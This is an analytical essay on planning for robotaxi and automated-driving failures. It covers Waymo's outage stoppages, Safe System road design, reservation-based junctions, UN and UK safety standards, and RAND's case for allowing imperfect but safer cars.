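A single car at a dark intersection has a strong reason to stop. If it goes when it shouldn't, it may hit a pedestrian or drive into the path of a car that isn't slowing down, whereas an unnecessary stop delays the people behind it by a few minutes. Uber's car in Tempe kept going toward an object it could not identify, and a woman died. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that the confirmations were unnecessary, since the cars presumably requested them at the intersections that were hardest to assess.

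This reasoning treats the delay as a small, fixed cost. It is small when one car stops, because other traffic can go around. Suppose a street has two lanes in the same direction, and a stopped car blocks each lane with chance *b*, independently of the other. An ambulance can't get through when both are blocked, which has a chance of *b*²:

- with *b* = 2 percent, 0.04 percent of streets are closed
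- with *b* = 20 percent, 4 percent are closed

Ten times as many blocked lanes close a hundred times as many two-lane streets. A single stopped car can close a street with one lane. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out from images of that evening that stopped robotaxis also block one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately.

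Stopping may therefore have been the right choice for most of the cars but a bad policy for the fleet. An injury made worse by a late ambulance would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. The city's filing does not say what happened to the patient who waited the extra 40 minutes.

Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), because California often loses power. Waymo had handled smaller outages without such trouble, which may have made its procedure look adequate. But problems with its hotline had already appeared during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

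### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when it had fewer cars. It now marks areas that have lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. An alert warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and given its hotline workers more training, but it would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

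Fewer requests to agents shorten the queue, but some of the crossings that an agent would have stopped will now go ahead. How much this matters depends on how often agents caught a real mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed. Agents also make mistakes, as one did when misjudging the school bus in Austin.

San Francisco can't impose its own rules on robotaxis because the state regulates them. A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. It also lets emergency services order cars out of an area. The city has asked state regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo at first treated even the number of stops as confidential, and released it only after a hearing in January.

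At the federal level, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that no standard governs remote assistance. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars request help. The report focuses on where agents work, what licences they hold and how quickly signals travel, but barely covers their capacity to handle many requests at once, which failed in San Francisco. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

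China responded more forcefully. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service, and a few weeks later Beijing stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. A draft national standard would require a car to handle the loss of its connection or remote assistance safely by itself. Passengers in outlying districts of Wuhan could hail some cars again in August, but in November Baidu was still running road tests there to prepare for a phased return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

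San Francisco has had two more mass stoppages since Waymo's changes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several caused jams on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event tested the new procedure for dark signals, because a crowd caused the first and flooding caused the second.

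## Roads, vehicles and rules designed for an automated driver that fails

Waymo responded to the power cut mainly by trying to make its cars get stuck less often. Road-safety engineers developed a different approach for human drivers. They assume errors will keep happening, so they design roads and vehicles, and set speeds, so that those errors do little harm.

### Vision Zero and the Safe System

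In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads. Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, explain how the policy divides responsibility. Road users must follow the rules. The system's designers, including road authorities and carmakers, are ultimately responsible for the safety of the whole system. If road users fail to follow the rules and people get hurt, the designers must do more.

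The Safe System is the more general name for this approach. It starts from the facts that people make mistakes and that the human body can withstand only so much force. Safe System engineers accept that some crashes will happen and try to make them survivable, whereas traditional safety programmes tried to prevent every crash, mostly by correcting drivers. A roundabout, for example, slows cars down and changes the angle at which they collide, even though it doesn't make drivers more attentive. According to Lie and Tingvall, roundabouts cut the risk of death in the relevant crashes by 80 to 90 percent compared with fast junctions with signals, as do central barriers compared with undivided roads.

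The International Transport Forum, which doubted that automation would cut deaths by 90 percent, argues that a road system built to absorb human error will also tolerate machine error. Physics supports this, because the force of a crash depends on speed, mass and what the car hits, whether a person or a machine was steering. The crash cushion at Mountain View was already damaged when the car hit it. If it had been intact, it would have protected the driver from Autopilot's steering error just as it would have protected a driver who had fallen asleep.

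The argument is weaker for errors that cause harm without a high-speed impact. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian at no more than 7.7 mph (12 km/h), far below the speeds at which road designers worry about an impact. The Waymo that delayed an ambulance in San Francisco didn't hit anything. Lower speed limits and better barriers would not have helped in either case, so designers also need to plan for what a car does after a crash and how other people can move it.

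The Forum applies the same reasoning to cars that hand control back to a person. It recommends avoiding such handovers, or allowing them only where a badly managed handover will not kill or seriously injure anyone. Using Autopilot on a road with crossing trucks would not meet that condition.

### A speed limit that depends on the brakes

In 2011 Volvo Cars and the Swedish Transport Administration worked out safe speeds by starting from what people can survive:

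safe travel speed = survivable impact speed + speed that automatic braking removes before impact

They assumed that people in a good car could survive a crash that changed its speed by 60 km/h without life-threatening injuries, and that the best cars could slow by 20 km/h before the impact. On a road with no central barrier, this allows a travel speed of 60 + 20 = 80 km/h. For pedestrians, they assumed that an impact at 30 km/h was safe and that the car would slow by 10 km/h first, which allows 40 km/h.

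The following examples are illustrations and not part of the Swedish calculation. If the automatic braking fails and nobody else brakes, the car hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h instead of 30. If two cars of equal weight collide head-on on the faster road, each car's speed changes by half of their combined speed.

| Which cars brake | Speeds at impact | Change of speed for each car | Energy compared with the survivable crash |
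|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 and 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 1.0 times |
| One | 80 and 60 km/h | 70 km/h | 1.4 times |
| Neither | 80 and 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 1.8 times |

When one car fails to brake, the crash is also worse for the people in the other car, whose brakes worked. The pedestrian's crash involves 1.8 times the energy too, since (40/30)² equals (80/60)².

Better brakes can make this problem larger. Lie and Tingvall report that automatic braking can now reduce a car's speed by almost 35 km/h before impact, and that most investments in safety lead to higher "safe" speeds. With 35 km/h of braking, the Swedish formula would allow 95 km/h on the undivided road. If the brakes then failed on both cars, the crash would have 2.5 times the survivable energy. This is Woods's law of stretched systems applied to a speed limit. Road authorities could avoid this risk by setting the limit at 60 km/h,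 or by building a central barrier so that a failure does not lead to a head-on crash.

Automation also changes how often automatic emergency brakes fail when they are needed. A human driver's inattention and a fault in the brakes are mostly independent, so if the brakes miss 5 percent of emergencies, they miss 50 out of 1,000 that inattentive drivers cause. In an automated car, the same cameras and software may drive the car and decide when to brake hard. If the software fails to detect a truck, it will not brake for it either, so the brakes might miss most of 1,000 emergencies that the software causes. Uber's car in Tempe had this weakness because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking system. An emergency brake with its own sensors and software would keep the driving and braking failures more nearly independent.

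### A junction without traffic lights

Some proposals for automated traffic use the cars' precision to remove safety margins. The best known is a junction without signals, which Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin and described at length in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). It works as follows:

1. An approaching car radios a computer at the junction, the intersection manager, with its size, its expected arrival time and speed, and the direction in which it wants to leave.
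2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
3. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it refuses, and the car asks again.
4. No car may enter without a reservation.

Cars from all directions can then cross at once, narrowly missing one another. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), which builds on the design, reports that delays were far shorter than at traffic lights in simulations with balanced traffic and only automated cars.

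The design handles lost messages well. A car that receives no message has no reservation and waits, so the worst result is a delay. A burst tyre is more dangerous, because cars inside the junction ignore what their sensors show about other vehicles and so drive into one that stops unexpectedly. They have to ignore this information because an ordinary near miss looks like an imminent collision.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated this by making one car stop dead at a random place in a busy junction. They treated any car that touched a crashed car as crashed too, and counted the crashed cars after 60 seconds. They then added two safeguards. The manager stops granting reservations as soon as it registers a crash, and it broadcasts a warning. Cars that receive the warning start to rely on their sensors again, and those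 that have not yet entered stay out. Cars already inside brake only if they are about to hit something, because stopping them all would put more obstacles in the way.

| Average number of cars crashed | Three lanes each way in | Six lanes each way in | Six lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 27.9 | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| No new reservations, and no car receives the warning | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.35 |
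| No new reservations, and every car receives the warning | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.50 |

The last column is not a clean test of human drivers, because Dresner and Stone used only a third as much traffic with them.

At the six-lane junction, refusing new reservations accounts for 98 percent of the improvement. This simple safeguard works even if no car receives the warning. However, the manager must know that a crash has happened, and the simulation assumes that the crashed car reports it immediately. If the report does not arrive, cars keep entering the junction. The International Transport Forum recommends that avoiding a crash should never depend on shared external communication alone, but cars that ignore their own sensors inside a junction depend on it heavily.

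Dresner and Stone planned carefully for mechanical failure but assumed that the automated drivers would be "infallible". They started from an estimate that driver error causes over 95 percent of accidents, and supposed that automation would eliminate all such error. For every 100 crashes today, 5 would remain. Even at 3.23 cars each, these would involve about 16 cars, compared with at least 100 now. From this they calculated a reduction of over 80 percent.

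The next table repeats their calculation for the six-lane junction, using two of the other figures people have proposed for the share of crashes that automation would prevent. It leaves out any new kinds of crash.

| Share of crashes removed | Crashes left | Cars crashed, no safeguards | Cars crashed, no warning received | Cars crashed, every warning received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 455 | 16 | 9 |
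| 72% | 28 | 2,545 | 90 | 50 |
| 34% | 66 | 5,999 | 213 | 117 |

Without safeguards, the junction is several times more dangerous than today's junctions, even if automation eliminates every driver error. With safeguards, it is safer in the first two rows of the table but probably not in the third. The comparison is biased against the junction because it assumes very heavy traffic and counts only one car in each of today's crashes, when many involve two. It leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who can't reserve a crossing by radio.

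Roundabouts and reservation junctions both work without traffic lights. A roundabout slows everyone down so that a mistake does little damage. A reservation junction instead saves time by letting cars pass close together, so it needs working safeguards to keep one failure from causing a pile-up.

### How rules define "good enough"

Lawmakers have to decide how safe an automated car must be before anyone may sell it or run it as a taxi. Most of the recent rules compare it with a competent and careful human driver.

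United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. The car must not cause crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For situations such as another car cutting in, the regulation includes a model of how a competent and careful driver would react. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop on its own.

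The newer UN rules cover Levels 3 to 5. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two versions in June 2026, and *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) compares them. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, and it will bind countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it domestic law.

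Both rest on a principle in the draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

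This suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance. A car could pass a fixed test with a stationary school bus and still drive past a real one after a software update. The new rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars, report serious events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain. It isn't clear from that list whether passing a stopped school bus without a collision or emergency manoeuvre would count, although obeying traffic law is a separate requirement.

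The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it. Uber, Cruise and Boeing each had reasons for thinking their designs acceptable. An auditor who shares a company's assumptions may miss the same problems, such as the lack of evidence for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Automated vehicles could meet the first aim and still fail the second if they added enough traffic.

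ISO 21448, an engineering standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An older standard covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Cruise's car had no fault when it dragged the pedestrian, and Uber's software in Tempe was working as programmed. Engineers using ISO 21448 classify situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They look for unknown hazards so they can fix or avoid them, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The approach therefore assumes that some hazardous situations will remain undiscovered.

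| Rule | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable crashes | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same | Approved, but binding only where a country puts it into law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Law since May 2024, though in 2025 the government planned full operation only for late 2027 |
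| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from design limits or foreseeable misuse | Published in 2022, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the United Nations' notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, it will not take effect. UN News was wrong about this regulation when it expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

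The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that after a vote for the global regulation, each country is expected to start putting some or all of it into national law or to explain in writing why it can't.

### Who is the careful driver?

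A competent and careful driver is a harder standard to meet than the average driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drunk, tired and reckless drivers do 10 percent of all driving and have 40 percent of the crashes. Everyone else does 90 percent of the driving and has 60 percent of the crashes, so their crash rate is a third below average. An automated car 20 percent safer than the average driver would crash more often than they do, although replacing the average driver with it would still save lives.

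The phrase can also mean two different standards. Under the first, a car passes if it crashes no more often than careful drivers do over millions of miles. The second judges conduct in each situation, as when a British court asks whether someone's driving fell below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver. Waymo's crash record would probably meet the first standard, but its cars failed the second when they drove past stopped school buses. California acted on something like the second when it barred the cars from freeways without waiting for a collision.

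The UN rules largely let manufacturers decide what counts as a careful driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a model driver, a standard of behaviour or both, and no approach would be preferred. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group was still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

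This flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which method works best, but it would let a company whose vehicles have good crash statistics but behave oddly choose to be judged on the statistics alone. Requiring both kinds of evidence would be safer, since vehicles with a low crash rate can still behave dangerously.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to strict standards is that human drivers keep killing people during the delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, made this argument in 2017. They modelled road deaths if automated cars were allowed once they were slightly safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them earlier nearly always saved more lives, across a wide range of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve.

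A much simpler model, with invented rates, shows why. For each year,

deaths avoided = deaths without automation × share of driving automated × reduction in the death rate

Suppose 36,000 people die on the roads each year, roughly the current American total. Suppose also that automated cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers in the first year and improve by 5 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer in year 17. Once allowed, they take over another 2 percent of all driving each year.

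| | Allowed at 10% safer | Allowed at 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided in year 1 | 72 | 0 |
| Deaths avoided in years 1 to 16 | 58,752 | 0 |
| Share of driving automated in year 17 | 34% | 2% |
| Deaths avoided in year 17 | 11,016 | 648 |

Waiting leads to almost 59,000 additional deaths before the strict policy has allowed any cars. The difference in deaths then keeps growing for years, because the cars allowed early have had time to spread and have become just as safe as those the strict policy allows. If driving on public roads also helps companies improve their cars faster, the case for starting early is even stronger.

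The result assumes that the early cars are safer, that they keep improving, and that an early disaster does not set the technology back. Regulators may not be able to tell at the start whether the cars are safer, because fatal crashes are so rare. As for the risk of a disaster, suppose a scandal in year 3 takes every automated car off the road and delays the nearly perfect ones by a year. The early start has prevented only 720 deaths by then, while the delay causes 6,480 additional deaths over the ten years from year 17. But Waymo kept expanding after Cruise failed, so one company's disaster does not necessarily stop the others.

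GHSA, which represents US state highway safety offices, made a related complaint when IIHS published its comparison of Waymo with human drivers in July 2026. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. He argued that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard," as it was for seat belts and airbags.

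Adkins is right that the two kinds of death get unequal attention. He also wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to a single video or incident. That is good advice for deciding whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, but a single incident can be the first sign of a fault in every car, as the Atlanta school bus incident was.

### Planning for failure without demanding perfection

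Someone who demands perfection says that the cars may not drive until they stop making errors. Someone who plans for failure lets them drive and asks what will happen when they do. The harm a fleet does is roughly

number of errors × average harm per error

A perfect automated driver would never fail. Planning for failure mostly reduces the harm each failure does, and it can begin while failures are still common. If engineers halve both the number of failures and the average harm per failure, total harm falls by three quarters. But people who expect a perfect car have little reason to plan for failure, because a perfect car wouldn't need a plan.

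Demanding perfection can also make the cars much less useful. The Vienna Convention of 1968, the basis of traffic law in many countries, requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Lie and Tingvall think it more or less impossible for people to drive that way. An automated car could try, by keeping its speed *v* low enough that

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

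where *t* is the time it takes to react, *a* is how hard it brakes and *d* is how far it can see. Suppose it can see 60 metres and reacts in half a second. If it may brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it can travel at 92 km/h. If passengers also expect it never to brake harder than is comfortable, at about 2 metres per second squared, it must slow to 52. People might well give up on such a car and go back to driving themselves.

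Many of the plans that companies lacked in the earlier cases would have cost far less. Cruise could have made its cars stay still after a collision, and Waymo could have staffed its hotline well enough to answer a fire crew. Neither change would have required a better automated driver or a long delay.

Central barriers and roundabouts are expensive and take years to build, and lower speed limits lengthen everybody's journeys, although all three also protect people from human drivers. A company can't prepare separately for every possible failure, and a regulator who insisted on that would in effect be demanding perfection. The most useful preparations therefore work whatever the cause. For example, a low speed limit outside a school protects children from a drunk driver, a car with a faulty update and a car whose remote assistant gave the wrong answer.
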